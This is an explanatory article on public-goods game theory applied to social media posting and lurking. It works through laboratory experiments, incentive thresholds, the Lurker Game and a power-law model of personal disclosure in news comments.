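# Public-goods games as models of posting on social media, and how rewards and punishments change what they predict

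## The public-goods game and what it predicts

A public-goods game models a group that shares a common benefit. Each player decides how much to give to a pool, and everyone gets the same share of the payout, however much they gave. The name comes from the economic term "public good", which means something costly to provide that people can use whether or not they helped provide it, such as street lighting. Researchers have applied the game to social media, where a post takes effort to write and any user can read it. In this model, a user who reads but never posts (a "lurker") is a free rider, meaning someone who benefits from others' contributions without making any.

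The public-goods game's predictions are mostly arithmetic, and many arguments about likes, penalties and payments for posts amount to changing one number in the game. How well the game describes posting on social media depends on how platforms work.

### A worked example

Laboratories mostly use the linear version of the game, in which every token in the pool is worth as much as the last. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran it with four players who each held 20 tokens. Each player chooses how many tokens to keep and how many to put into the pool. The experimenter then multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four. A token given therefore becomes 1.6 tokens, of which the giver gets back 0.4. That 0.4 is the private return: what a contributor gets back personally from one unit of their own contribution. (The literature's usual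 name for it is the marginal per capita return.)

If all four players give everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and grows to 128, so each player receives 32. If nobody gives, each player keeps the original 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pool holds 60 and grows to 96, so everyone receives 24. The three contributors end with 24, and the free rider, who also kept 20, ends with 44.

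So free riding pays when the others give. It also pays when they don't:

| What the other three give in total | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from giving 0 | Gain from giving 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32 | 44 | 12 |
| 30 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 12 |

The gain from giving nothing is the same in every row because a player loses 0.6 on each token given, getting back only 0.4, and so avoids a loss of 12 by keeping all 20. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, the best reply to anything the other players might choose. But each token given also earns the other three players 0.4 each, or 1.2 in all. If all four players give nothing, each ends up with 20, when they could have had 32 each by giving everything.

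Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of player i in a group of n as

payoff = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), with a < 1 < na

where y is the starting stock of tokens, g is what a player gives and a is the private return. The condition a < 1 makes each token a loss to its giver. The condition na > 1 makes it a gain to the group. Any situation that meets both is a social dilemma of this kind. The private return is also tied to group size: it equals the multiplier divided by the number of players, as Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, set it out. Keep the multiplier at 1.6 and go from four players to forty, and the private return drops to 0.04. (The group as a whole still gains 0.6 on every token.)

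Many theoretical papers simplify further and let players choose only whether to give, which is closer to the decision whether to post. *Perceptual rationality* uses a version in which each contributor gives 1 unit, the total is multiplied by r, and the group of g players divides the result equally. Contributing then changes a player's own payoff by r/g − 1, which is negative whenever r is smaller than g. This is the earlier condition in different notation.

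### How large an incentive has to be

Suppose somebody (a government, a platform, the group itself) pays a bonus of s tokens for every token given. In the worked example, giving one more token now changes the giver's payoff by −1 + 0.4 + s. This is still negative with a bonus of 0.5, so the best reply is still to give nothing, but a bonus of 0.7 makes it positive, and the best reply becomes giving all 20. Giving only some of the tokens is not a best reply in either case, because the change in payoff is the same for the first token and the twentieth. A slightly larger bonus leads to slightly more giving only in games with non-linear payoffs. At exactly 0.6, players are indifferent and any pattern of giving is an equilibrium.

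A fine on each token kept has the same effect as an equal reward on each token given, because both change the difference in payoff between giving and keeping by the same amount. In general, a reward or fine of more than 1 − a per token moves the equilibrium from contributing nothing to contributing everything. For players who care only about average earnings, an uncertain fine has the same effect as a certain fine equal to its expected value, so a fine of 1.4 imposed half the time is equivalent to a certain fine of 0.7.

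But rewards and fines differ in who pays. A bonus of just above 0.6 on each of the 80 tokens costs a little over 48 tokens, which in this example happens to be about the whole gain from cooperating (128 − 80). If a fine works, nobody keeps any tokens, so nobody pays it.

*Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, by Putterman, Tyran and Kamei, came close to a direct test of the rule. Players sat in groups of five with a private return of 0.3, so the threshold was 0.7. Eight groups played four rounds without fines and then voted, every four rounds, on what to fine and how heavily. By the last twelve rounds, seven of the eight had voted in fines large enough to make full giving the best reply. In those seven groups, 419 of 420 decisions were to give everything, and the other was to give 19 tokens out of 20. The eighth group never agreed on a sufficient fine, and twice voted to fine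 people for contributing. In the comparison groups, which had no fines, giving started at about 40% and declined. These results fit the rule almost perfectly, but the groups chose their own fines, and people willing to vote for a heavy fine may also be inclined to give. Putterman, Tyran and Kamei therefore treat their estimates of the fines' effect as provisional.

In *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods*, Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter similarly report that the equilibrium predicted behaviour rather well once a different incentive scheme was in place.

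The rule describes how much people have an incentive to give, but they don't always start by giving that amount. Burton-Chellew and West collected ten games in which the private return was above 1, so giving everything was best for both the giver and the group. The 255 participants began by giving an average of 66% of what they had.

### What papers mean by "equilibrium"

So far, "equilibrium" has meant a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the worked example, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. Finding a Nash equilibrium requires knowing the players' incentives, but not how the players would reach it.

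Evolutionary game theorists usually use "equilibrium" to mean a stable state, a mix of strategies that a population returns to after a small disturbance as strategies that earn more spread. This doesn't require anyone to reason about the game. Suppose that in a large population some people always give 20 tokens and the rest always give 0. They meet in random groups of four, and people tend to copy whoever earns more. The standard equation for this process, the replicator dynamics, makes a strategy's share grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If x is the share of contributors, x changes at a rate proportional to −12 · x(1 − x), where 12 is the free rider's advantage from the table. This rate is negative whenever both types are present, so the share of contributors keeps falling. A population made up entirely of contributors would stay that way because there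 would be no free riders to copy, but it isn't stable, since a single free rider is enough to start the decline.

In the plain linear game, the two concepts pick out the same outcome. Giving players the option to stay out complicates this. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (2013) studies a game in which players either pay a fee to take part or stay out. The game splits each contribution among the *other* participants only, so contributors get nothing back from their own contributions. Free riders therefore do better than contributors. People who stay out do better than free riders, who have paid a fee to share an empty pool. Contributors do better than people who stay out, provided that the gain from mutual giving exceeds the fee. Each type can thus be replaced by another, and the population can cycle among the three without settling.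 *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025), which is in the same tradition, counts the equilibria with and without incentives and examines which are stable.

The third usage comes from computer simulation. In *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, Tamura and Morita (2024) give simulated players a trial-and-error rule called Q-learning, under which each player keeps a running score for each action and comes to favour the one that has brought the highest rewards. A researcher can run such a program for many rounds and report the average share of players who contribute. Researchers sometimes call that average an equilibrium too, but it is a measurement of one program at chosen settings, and a different learning rate or group size may change it. It does not prove that no player could gain by switching actions, or that the mix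 of actions would recover from a disturbance. Simulations are useful for games too complicated for algebra, which include most realistic models of a platform, but their results only show what happened in those runs.

### What people do in the laboratory

With real players the Nash prediction starts out badly wrong and gets better with every round. Burton-Chellew and West pooled 237 games with 17,940 participants, all with a private return below 1. People began by giving 49% of their tokens on average, and the figure fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. An earlier survey of 12 experiments, which Fehr and Gächter cite, found that 73% of players gave nothing in the last round. Fehr and Gächter's own players, in ten rounds of the four-person game above, ended by giving 1.9 tokens out of 20 when the groups changed every round and 3.2 when they stayed together. (That is without punishment; giving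 held up when players could pay to fine one another.)

Contributions decline but do not reach zero. In a 27-round experiment that *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* reanalyses, the average contribution fell from 6.5 tokens to 1.6 by the ninth round, then fell slowly to 1.1. About a fifth of the participants were still contributing something at the end. If the same share of users kept posting on a platform with millions of users, they would still produce a lot of posts.

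In repeated games, people also give more when the private return is higher, although the Nash equilibrium is to give nothing whether that return is 0.4 or 0.8. Many laboratories have replicated this finding. A higher return does not seem to increase giving in games played only once. When Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) doubled the return from 0.4 to 0.8 in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, giving stayed between 40% and 50%.

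### Conditional cooperation

The leading explanation for why people give, and why they stop, is conditional cooperation, meaning that people give more when others give more. Fischbacher and colleagues measured it by asking each of 44 students to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. The table then determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so a careless answer could cost money. The game was played once and anonymously, so students had no reputation to build.

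A purely selfish player should write 0 in every row, and 13 students (about 30%) did. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the contributions of the others. Another 14% matched the others up to about the halfway point and then gave less and less. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, covering more than 7,000 people, and again found that conditional cooperators were the most common type and that free riding was frequent.

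This cooperation is fragile because most conditional cooperators give slightly less than the others do. Only 12% of their entries in the 2001 experiment were above what the others gave. If everyone in a hypothetical group gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and are below 2 by the ninth round, even with no free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this idea by having 140 people both fill in the tables and play ten rounds. They concluded that imperfect matching is enough to produce the decline, whether or not free riders are present. Some people may also change type. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that a significant fraction of conditional cooperators became outright free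 riders during the experiment, while the reverse was rare.

Burton-Chellew and West think much of this is wrong about players' motives. In their view, many players are confused at first and learn from their own earnings that giving loses money. They point out that giving falls faster in small groups and at low private returns, where players can more easily see the effect of their own choices. Giving also starts at only 66% in games where it is profitable, which is hard to explain if players understand the rules and like helping others.

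Researchers still disagree about how much of the giving in these games comes from confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made players pass a quiz before starting, reported that at most 4% still misunderstood, and attributed the giving to social preferences. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of the players in one of those studies had failed a different comprehension question after passing the quiz. Other evidence counts against confusion. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* found that telling people which strategy earns the most had no significant effect on what they gave. Giving also jumps back up when an experimenter pauses and restarts the game, as it did in Putterman's comparison groups, and this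 should not happen if players had merely learned that giving loses money.

People probably both match the contributions they see and learn which choices give them the highest private return, but nobody has established how much of their behavior each process explains. If people match what they see, showing them that others contribute should raise contributions even when the private return stays the same. If they are mostly learning which choices give the highest return, this will do little, and the private return has to change.

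## Whether a post is a contribution to a public good

These predictions carry over to a platform only if writing a post is like putting tokens into the pool. The case that it is has five premises:

1. One person's reading does not use a post up.
2. Nobody can keep readers out.
3. Posting costs effort.
4. The poster gets back less than the post cost.
5. Posts benefit other people on balance.

The premises about reading are economists' definition of a public good. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can stop people from using it. The other premises, that posting is a loss to the poster (a < 1 in Fehr and Gächter's notation) and a gain to the group (na > 1), create the dilemma.

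The consequences depend on which premise fails. If people gain more from posting than they give up, they will post without any added incentive. If posts do more harm than good, the best outcome is that nobody posts. If somebody can keep readers out, that person can require money or posts in return for access.

Posts vary too much for one answer to cover them all, so the premises need testing on specific kinds of post: a Wikipedia edit, an answer on a programming forum, a product review, a holiday photo for friends, a copied viral post, and spam.

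### Where the argument comes from

Fulk, Flanagin and colleagues (1996), in *Connective and Communal Public Goods in Interactive Communication Systems*, applied the theory of public goods to e-mail, bulletin boards and shared databases. They distinguished "connectivity", the ability to reach other members directly, as by telephone, from "communality", a common store of information, such as a library or a bulletin board. Someone who reads a bulletin board but never posts is a free rider, while someone who stops answering the phone isn't, because that person also loses the benefit of having one. The argument therefore applies to posts that go into a common store and fits private messages badly.

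For common stores, Fulk and colleagues drew on Connolly and Thorn's observation that contributors already know what they contribute, so each contribution benefits every user except the one who made it. Fulk and colleagues' running example is a database in which police agencies share intelligence on drug cartels. Every agency would like to read the others' tips, but an agency that posts its own may expose its informants.

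The step to social media came later. Toriumi and Yamamoto (2012), in *ソーシャルメディアにおける協調の進化* ("The evolution of cooperation in social media"), argued that sites like Facebook and Twitter have the character of a public good, because posts cost something to write and anyone can use them. With a third author they then wrote down payoffs for groupware, meaning workplace sharing tools such as Slack. In the version that Toriumi, Yamamoto and Okada (2016), in *Exploring an Effective Incentive System on a Groupware*, give, each user either posts or doesn't:

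poster's payoff = (benefit per post × number of other users' posts) − cost of posting

reader's payoff = benefit per post × number of other users' posts

In a game with 20 users, each post lowers the poster's payoff by 1 and raises every other user's by 1.5. If everyone posts, each user gains 28.5 from the other 19 posts and loses 1 for their own, which leaves 27.5. A user who stops posting while the others continue gets 28.5. If nobody posts, everyone gets 0, and a lone poster would get −1. Not posting is better by 1 whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is that nobody posts.

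A post is non-rival, so every reader gets the full 1.5 whether 20 people read it or 20,000, whereas a token in the laboratory game is split among more people as the group grows. If a post takes effort worth 1 to write and is worth only 0.01 to each reader, the group gains overall once the post has more than 100 readers, but the poster still loses 1 however many people read it.

### Does reading use a post up?

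Taken literally, this premise holds for all six examples, including spam. Ten thousand programmers can read the same forum answer and it will still be there. Few physical goods fit the premise as well, and Fulk and colleagues point out that even a public park fills up. They add that information can lose value when its owner shares it, as a trade secret does, but that loss falls on the poster and doesn't leave less for the next reader.

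The usual objection to treating a post as a contribution to a public good is that attention is scarce. Many people can read the same post without keeping others from it, but each reader has limited time and a feed has only one top slot. A post that takes the slot pushes another one down and draws readers away from it.

How much this matters depends on how people find posts. Someone who searches for an error message and lands on the right forum answer loses nothing from the millions of other answers on the site. Fulk and colleagues saw in 1996 that irrelevant material could spoil a database, and that search and filtering could offset the problem. A feed is different. There, the benefit of a post is what the reader gets from it minus what they would have got from the post it displaced. For a copied viral post that many readers have already seen, the difference may be zero or less. Toriumi and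 colleagues' payoffs leave this out, because they count the twentieth post as worth just as much as the first. (Formal models of competition for attention, in the next section, drop that assumption.)

*Mechanism Design for Incentivizing Social Media Contributions* (Singh, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2011) makes the opposite assumption, that a second contribution adds nothing. Its example is an unattended bag at a train station. Everyone gains if at least one passer-by reports it, but only those who report it go to any trouble. Suppose there are two passers-by, and the trouble cancels half of a reporter's gain. Each would rather leave the report to the other, but would report the bag if sure that the other wouldn't, so it is not an equilibrium for both to stay silent. In one equilibrium each reports half the time, and the chance that somebody reports is 75%. With more passers-by, each relies more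 on the rest, and the chance that somebody reports falls towards 50% as the crowd grows.

Posting the first correct answer to a programming question, or being the first to fix a wrong date on Wikipedia, is more like reporting the bag than putting a token in a pool. So is reviewing a product, up to a point, since the two-hundredth review of a kettle adds little to what buyers can learn from the others. For posts like these, the prediction is too few contributions rather than none.

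### Can anyone keep readers out?

Someone can nearly always exclude some people from seeing a post. Fulk and colleagues found it difficult to think of a communication system that could not exclude some users on some grounds. Sites require accounts, and groups approve their members. Toubia and Stephen, in *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media*, cite an estimate that about 8% of Twitter accounts were "protected", so that only approved followers could read their posts. Of the six cases, the holiday photo is the clearest, since the poster chooses who sees it. Economists call a non-rival but excludable good a club good, and cable television is the standard example.

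Exclusion makes the group smaller without removing the dilemma inside it. If twelve friends share an album, each of them can look at the photos and upload none. Fulk and colleagues make the same point about small coalitions that keep a database to themselves: the theory applies to each coalition as a smaller public. (They call a system that combines a common pool with private ones a "hybrid good".)

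The game also requires less than the textbook definition of a public good. People who post nothing must be able to read, and a site that requires an account but no posts meets that condition. Only a rule that makes reading depend on posting, such as a contribution quota, would violate it. Fulk and colleagues describe two problems with such rules. Checking the quality of contributions takes a lot of work, so people can meet the requirement with junk. Shutting out silent members can also hurt everyone else. For example, a police agency cut off from the shared database may accidentally interfere with another agency's operation.

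A related complaint is that the pool has an owner, and a company that sells advertising next to its users' posts looks more like a business with unpaid suppliers than like a town maintaining its street lights. Singh and colleagues decide what counts as a public good by who can use the product. Wikipedia's editors create one because anyone can read the result "like 'sunshine'", whereas workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, don't because their employer keeps what they produce. By that test, a commercial forum also qualifies as long as its owner leaves the answers open, and who collects the advertising money changes neither the poster's effort nor the reader's benefit.

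The owner does change the game in another way, because it gains from every contribution and can afford to reward it, whereas players in the laboratory have only each other. Singh and colleagues note that much of this reward, in the form of reputation points and extra features, costs the owner almost nothing and is worth far more to users. But people who would give freely to a group may feel differently about giving to a company, and the payoffs above don't account for that.

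### Does posting cost anything?

The 1996 paper shares an author with a later critique of this premise, *Reconceptualizing Collective Action in the Contemporary Media Environment* (2005). In it, Bimber, Flanagin and Stohl argue that free riding explains little when people publish information with little effort or without meaning to contribute to anything. They add that in some settings, keeping information private takes more effort than sharing it. They describe an IBM employee who sent the chief executive an angry e-mail about changes to the company's pensions. Colleagues forwarded it, discussion groups formed, and a union campaign grew out of them. It is hard to identify a point at which anyone weighed whether to contribute to a public good.

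They also cite two studies of shared databases in which the perceived cost of contributing had little or no bearing on whether people contributed. They still apply the older theory to contributions that are deliberate and costly, such as estate agents' entries in a shared listing service.

Many posts on social media take little effort. *Neglecting Long-Term Risks*, a paper on self-disclosure online, describes sharing personal content as a matter of a few clicks. Toubia and Stephen assume that a tweet takes five seconds, though at the late-2011 rate of 250 million tweets a day, that would add up to almost 40 years of users' combined time each day.

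The dilemma can remain even when a post takes little effort, because someone who gets nothing from a five-second post still does better not to write it. But a very small private benefit is then enough to make posting worthwhile, and the examples differ in how large that benefit must be. A sourced paragraph on Wikipedia or a tested piece of code can take an hour. A review takes some minutes. The photo and the copied post take seconds, and software does most of a spammer's posting.

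The effort of posting also depends on the person. Toriumi and colleagues observe that an answer can be trivial for one user to give and very valuable to the user who asked. An expert who knows the answer by heart faces a different game from a beginner who would have to look it up.

### Do posters get back less than they spend?

The premise that a post is a contribution to a public good is the weakest in these models. In Toriumi and colleagues' basic payoffs, a poster gets nothing from their own post, but there is a good deal of evidence that real posters get something.

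Part of the reward for posting comes from self-expression. According to Scientific American's *Our Own Words Enchant Us*, the psychologists Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell studied 195 volunteers and found that people would give up money to talk about themselves. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives Underlying Excessive and Problematic Social Networking* also suggests that self-expression may be satisfying regardless of how other people judge the post. If so, someone who posts a holiday photo may benefit enough to justify the effort before anyone has looked at it.

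People also post for the sake of their image. Toubia and Stephen cite a survey in which people who uploaded videos gave reasons like "I seek fame" and "It is fun", and another in which contributors to consumer-opinion sites wanted to look like clever consumers. In their own experiment on Twitter, described in a later section, they found signs of both enjoyment and concern for image. Spammers post to make money.

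Singh and colleagues contrast social media with open-source software, where a good contribution can lead to a job. They think such career benefits are rare among people who upload videos or edit Wikipedia.

A large audience can itself be a reward for contributing, so people who read without contributing can still help a public good. Timothy Lee argued in a 2008 blog post, quoted at length in *All the Web's a Stage* (Slee 2008), that Wikipedia's enormous number of readers is one of the main attractions of writing for it. *Wikipedia and participatory culture*, an article about why fans edit entries on their favourite shows, supports this by describing heavy use of an entry as a kind of silent approval that encourages the fan to edit more. In the follow-up, Princeton CITP's *Wikipedia as a Public Good*, Lee proposed the phrase "free-riding opportunity". More readers mean more potential contributors,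 so a site should want as many readers as it can get.

A little algebra shows how far this departs from the standard game. Suppose a poster gets v from the writing itself and w from each reader. Posting then pays if

v + w × (number of readers) > cost of posting

With a cost of 1, v = 0.2 and w = 0.01, a user gains by posting once there are more than 80 readers. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. A larger audience raises the private return to posting, whereas a larger group lowers the private return in the laboratory game. A user who only reads therefore benefits the poster slightly.

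Toriumi, Yamamoto and Okada have themselves written that huge platforms never worry about free riding, while many managers of small ones do. Lee's argument would explain this, but so would the difference in size. If only one user in a thousand posts, a site with a hundred million users can still fill its pages, but a company forum with fifty members can't.

Judd Antin, the Berkeley researcher Lee was replying to, accepted that extra readers cost Wikipedia almost nothing, but thought that turning some of them into editors would still help a great deal. He said Wikipedia was wrong on many topics and skewed towards computer science and popular culture at the expense of history and literature. He also pointed to the many systems that never attract enough contributors to get going, which are easy to overlook because people mostly study the sites that survived.

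Antin's complaint about the skew suggests the best defence of the public-goods model. Suppose an article would take effort that its author values at 1, give the author enjoyment worth 0.9 and be worth 50 to readers. Nobody writes it, because the effort outweighs the enjoyment. People write the articles they enjoy writing, and enjoyment is a poor guide to what readers lack. The existence of enthusiastic posters therefore refutes the prediction that nobody contributes, but not the prediction that people contribute too little of what others need.

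Defenders of the model can also count enjoyment as part of the private return. Toriumi and colleagues similarly say that the costs and benefits of rewards include psychological ones. This is reasonable, but defenders then need a separate measure of enjoyment, such as the money that Tamir and Mitchell's volunteers gave up. If the only evidence that users enjoy posting is that they post, the model fits every possible outcome and so can't predict which one will occur.

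### Do posts benefit other people?

Spam is not a contribution to a public good. Toriumi and colleagues count only "appropriate" knowledge as a contribution and treat posting anything else as equivalent to posting nothing. This keeps the algebra simple, but real spam is worse than silence because it wastes readers' time. For harmful posts, the best outcome would be the Nash equilibrium of the public-goods game, in which nobody posts, and the "free riders" would be acting considerately by staying silent.

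Incentives can make this worse. Fulk and colleagues warn that when the reward for contributing exceeds the cost, people will supply quantity instead of quality. In their police example, agencies that take part in an investigation receive a share of the assets seized from drug dealers. If an agency's share depended on how much information it supplied, it would have no reason to hold back tips that were irrelevant or already known. A platform that rewards users for the number of reviews or forum answers they post runs the same risk.

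*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence against the premise for whole platforms. It reports experiments that used real incentives to estimate what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms made the students better off. The total was negative once the researchers counted the harm that a platform does to people who don't use it. Some active users would have preferred a world without the platform they were using.

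UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a theoretical model in which people who gain status from a platform join early, and their presence increases the social disadvantage of staying away until even people who dislike the platform sign up. In this model, heavy use of a platform doesn't prove that its users benefit from it.

These findings concern whole platforms, and the experiments covered only two, so they don't show that a typical post does harm. They provide almost no evidence about a forum answer that fixes somebody's code. But they are a reason not to assume that posts benefit the group on a platform made up mostly of photos and short videos. A model that makes that assumption may be wrong even about whether the effect is positive or negative.

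Of the six examples, the Wikipedia edit, the forum answer and the honest review fit the game best, but they fit it only for users who wouldn't enjoy writing them.

| Example | Reading doesn't use it up | Nobody keeps readers out | Costs effort | Poster gets back less than the cost | Benefits others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the user | Usually |
| Programming answer | Yes | Yes, on an open forum | Yes, less for experts | Depends on the user | Usually, if it is the first good one |
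| Product review | Yes | Yes | Some | Depends on the user | If honest, and less after the first few |
| Holiday photo for friends | Yes | No (club good) | Very little | Probably not | Friends, perhaps |
| Copied viral post | Yes | Usually | Almost none | Probably not | Little or not at all |
| Spam | Yes | Usually | Very little | No | No |

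## Games in which some users post and others only read

The linear public-goods game predicts that nobody posts, but many people on real platforms do. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment. The figure for 2024 was 61%, but Ofcom changed its survey method between the two surveys and describes the trend as only indicative.

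A few people also post far more than the rest. Pew Research Center (2024) found that about half of US adults on TikTok had never posted a video, and that the most active quarter made 98% of the group's public videos. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, studied 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. The most active tenth of commenters wrote half the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. Those figures leave out everyone who read the news and never commented. According to a popular rule of thumb, 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% produce most of the content, but Kim and Noh point out that nobody has tested it rigorously.

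In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) examined posts, likes and comments on X, YouTube and the lightly moderated network Gab. Inequality between users stayed broadly stable over time on each platform, with some exceptions. They attribute this to structural constraints on visibility and participation. They may be right, but several quite different games produce a stable split between posters and readers, so we can't tell from stability which game people are playing.

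The linear public-goods game can't predict that some users will post while others only read if all users are identical. Each user's gain from posting is the same however many others post, so either everyone should post or nobody should. A model can predict a mix only if users differ or if the gain from posting depends on what others do.

### The Lurker Game

Javarone, Interdonato and Tagarelli (2016), in *Modeling Evolutionary Dynamics of Lurking in Social Networks*, proposed a game specifically about lurking. Each poster pays one coin, and every user, poster or lurker, then receives an amount that depends on the number of posters:

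poster's payoff = rν × (number of posters) − 1

lurker's payoff = rν × (number of posters)

Here r is a multiplier, as in the laboratory game, and ν (nu), which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well posts match users' interests. Users don't divide the pool, so each post is worth rν to every user, and rν is also the author's private return.

Users change their behaviour by imitation. The model picks two users, x and y, one of whom posts while the other lurks, and y copies x with probability

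1 / (1 + exp[(y's payoff − x's payoff) / K])

where K sets how much chance enters into the decision. Javarone and colleagues use K = 0.5. When everyone shares one pool, a lurker is always exactly one coin ahead of a poster, so a poster who meets a lurker switches with probability 88%, and a lurker who meets a poster switches with probability 12%. Posting dies out whatever the values of r and ν. Javarone and colleagues say that this confirms that lurking is the Nash equilibrium.

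That is true only when rν is below 1. Whether an outcome is a Nash equilibrium depends on what a user would gain by switching. A lurker who starts posting adds one post to the pool, which changes that user's own payoff by rν − 1. Javarone and colleagues set r = 2 in their simulations, so a lurker gains by switching whenever ν is above 0.5.

For example, suppose that ν is 0.8 and that 10 of 20 users post. Posters get 15 and lurkers get 16, so a lurker has no reason to copy a poster. But if one lurker started posting, there would be 11 posters and that user would get 16.6. Each user does better by posting, whatever the others do, and if all 20 posted, each would get 31. Yet if users imitate whoever is doing better, they end up with no one posting and everyone getting 0.

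The imitation rule hides this because it compares two users of the same pool. Both benefit equally from the poster's contribution, so the benefit cancels out and only the cost of posting is left. In the earlier evolutionary example, people met in separate random groups of four, so the comparison did include what contributors' tokens added to their own group.

If rν is below 1, a platform needs to give users an added incentive to post. If it is above 1, users already have an incentive but haven't noticed it, and telling them about it might solve the problem. People on a real platform probably don't learn by comparing payoffs in this way, though, since nobody can see how much a silent user enjoys reading.

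To encourage users to keep posting, Javarone and colleagues add a prize. Every k rounds, a user who has kept posting receives k coins. With a single pool, this refunds everything the user has paid in since the last prize. Anyone who keeps posting long enough to receive the prize therefore gains rν per round, and posting is profitable at any value of ν.

They then simulate 5,000 users on networks, with an average of four neighbours each. Half start as posters. Users play in several overlapping groups and copy only people they are linked to. On each network there is a critical value of ν above which posters take over and below which lurkers do:

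| Network | Critical ν |
|---|---|
| Ring, with links only to the nearest users | 0.60 |
| Ring with about 30% of links rewired at random | 0.44 |
| Ring with about 50% rewired | 0.42 |
| Ring with about 80% rewired | 0.41 |
| Network with a few very well-connected hubs | 0.22 |

These values held for prizes every one to five rounds. Hubs probably help because a well-connected user plays in many groups and can earn a lot in one round, which makes a posting hub attractive to copy. On the ring, imitation again leads users to act against their self-interest. At ν = 0.55, lurkers win, although a user who switched to posting would gain 0.1 in every group even without a prize.

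When users carried their earnings over from round to round, the critical values fell to about 0.4 on the ring and 0.1 on the network with hubs. The results were also less reliable, because lurkers sometimes won above the critical value. Javarone and colleagues suspect that very large payoffs added noise.

The Lurker Game is a poor explanation of why some people post and others only read. Posters and lurkers coexist only when ν is close to its critical value; otherwise, one type takes over. Javarone and colleagues present ν as a measure of how much users' interests vary, but all users in a run have the same ν, so in practice it just makes every post worth less. They also don't compare the model with data from a platform.

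### When each extra contribution adds less

A stable mix appears easily once contributions have diminishing returns. Griffin, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2019), in *Power Law Public Goods Game for Personal Information Sharing in News Commentaries*, built such a game and fitted it to data. The contribution in their game is personal disclosure, such as mentioning one's age, religion or home town in a comment on a news article. They assume that disclosure makes a discussion livelier, and that everyone in the discussion benefits equally from the number of comments. If m people disclose something, the payoffs are

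payoff of a user who discloses = A × m^γ − β

payoff of a user who doesn't = A × m^γ

where β is that user's cost of giving up some privacy. The exponent γ (gamma) determines the shape of the curve. If it is 1, each discloser adds the same amount and the game is linear again. If it is below 1, each adds less than the one before.

The m-th discloser adds A × m^γ − A × (m − 1)^γ. Line users up from the lowest privacy cost to the highest. It is then a Nash equilibrium for exactly the first m to disclose if two conditions hold:

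- the m-th user's cost is no more than what the m-th discloser adds;
- the next user's cost is at least what one more discloser would add.

The first condition means that no discloser gains by going quiet, and the second that no one else gains by joining in.

Griffin and colleagues estimated log A = 2.20 and γ = 0.71 from 1,977 articles on the Huffington Post, TechCrunch, CNBC and ABC News. If the logarithm is natural, A is about 9. (With base 10 it would be about 158, so an article with a single discloser would be expected to have 158 comments. The articles averaged about 30.) That gives:

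| Disclosers | Expected comments | Added by the last discloser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 24.1 | 4.5 |

Suppose ten people are in the discussion and disclosing is as bad for each of them as losing 4.8 comments. The third discloser gains slightly by disclosing, but a fourth would lose 0.3, so three people disclose. They get 14.9 each, while the seven free riders get 19.7. Any three of the ten can be the disclosers, which makes 120 equilibria of this kind, and there are others in which people disclose at random. Some people now contribute, where before nobody did, but the group would still do better with more disclosure, since a fourth discloser would give the other nine 4.5 each.

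The evidence for this curve is weaker than its fit suggests. The power-law model explains 51% of the variation between articles, and a straight line explains 53%. Griffin and colleagues prefer the power law partly because its errors look closer to a normal distribution, although five of their eight tests still reject normality. They also compare the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a model fits given its number of parameters. Lower scores are better, and the power law scores 3,026 and the straight line 18,289.

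That gap is misleading because the power-law model appears to predict the logarithm of the number of comments, while the straight line predicts the number itself. AIC values are comparable only when both models predict the same quantity. Putting the power-law model on the same scale adds twice the sum of the logged comment counts to its score. With an average of 30 comments, that adds at most about 13,400, which brings the score to 16,500 or less. The power law would still have the better score, but by a much smaller margin. Even this advantage may have little to do with diminishing returns. Errors are naturally larger for articles with hundreds of comments than for articles with five, and a model in logarithms allows for that, unlike an ordinary straight line.

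A bigger problem is that busy discussions contain more disclosers anyway. Griffin and colleagues used a program to label the comments, and it found disclosure in 18% of them. If every comment had an 18% chance of revealing something personal, articles with more comments would have more disclosers even if disclosure had no effect on anybody. Random variation in the number of disclosers could also push the estimated exponent below 1. To show that disclosure attracts comments, a study would need to look at what happens after someone discloses, or vary disclosure in an experiment.

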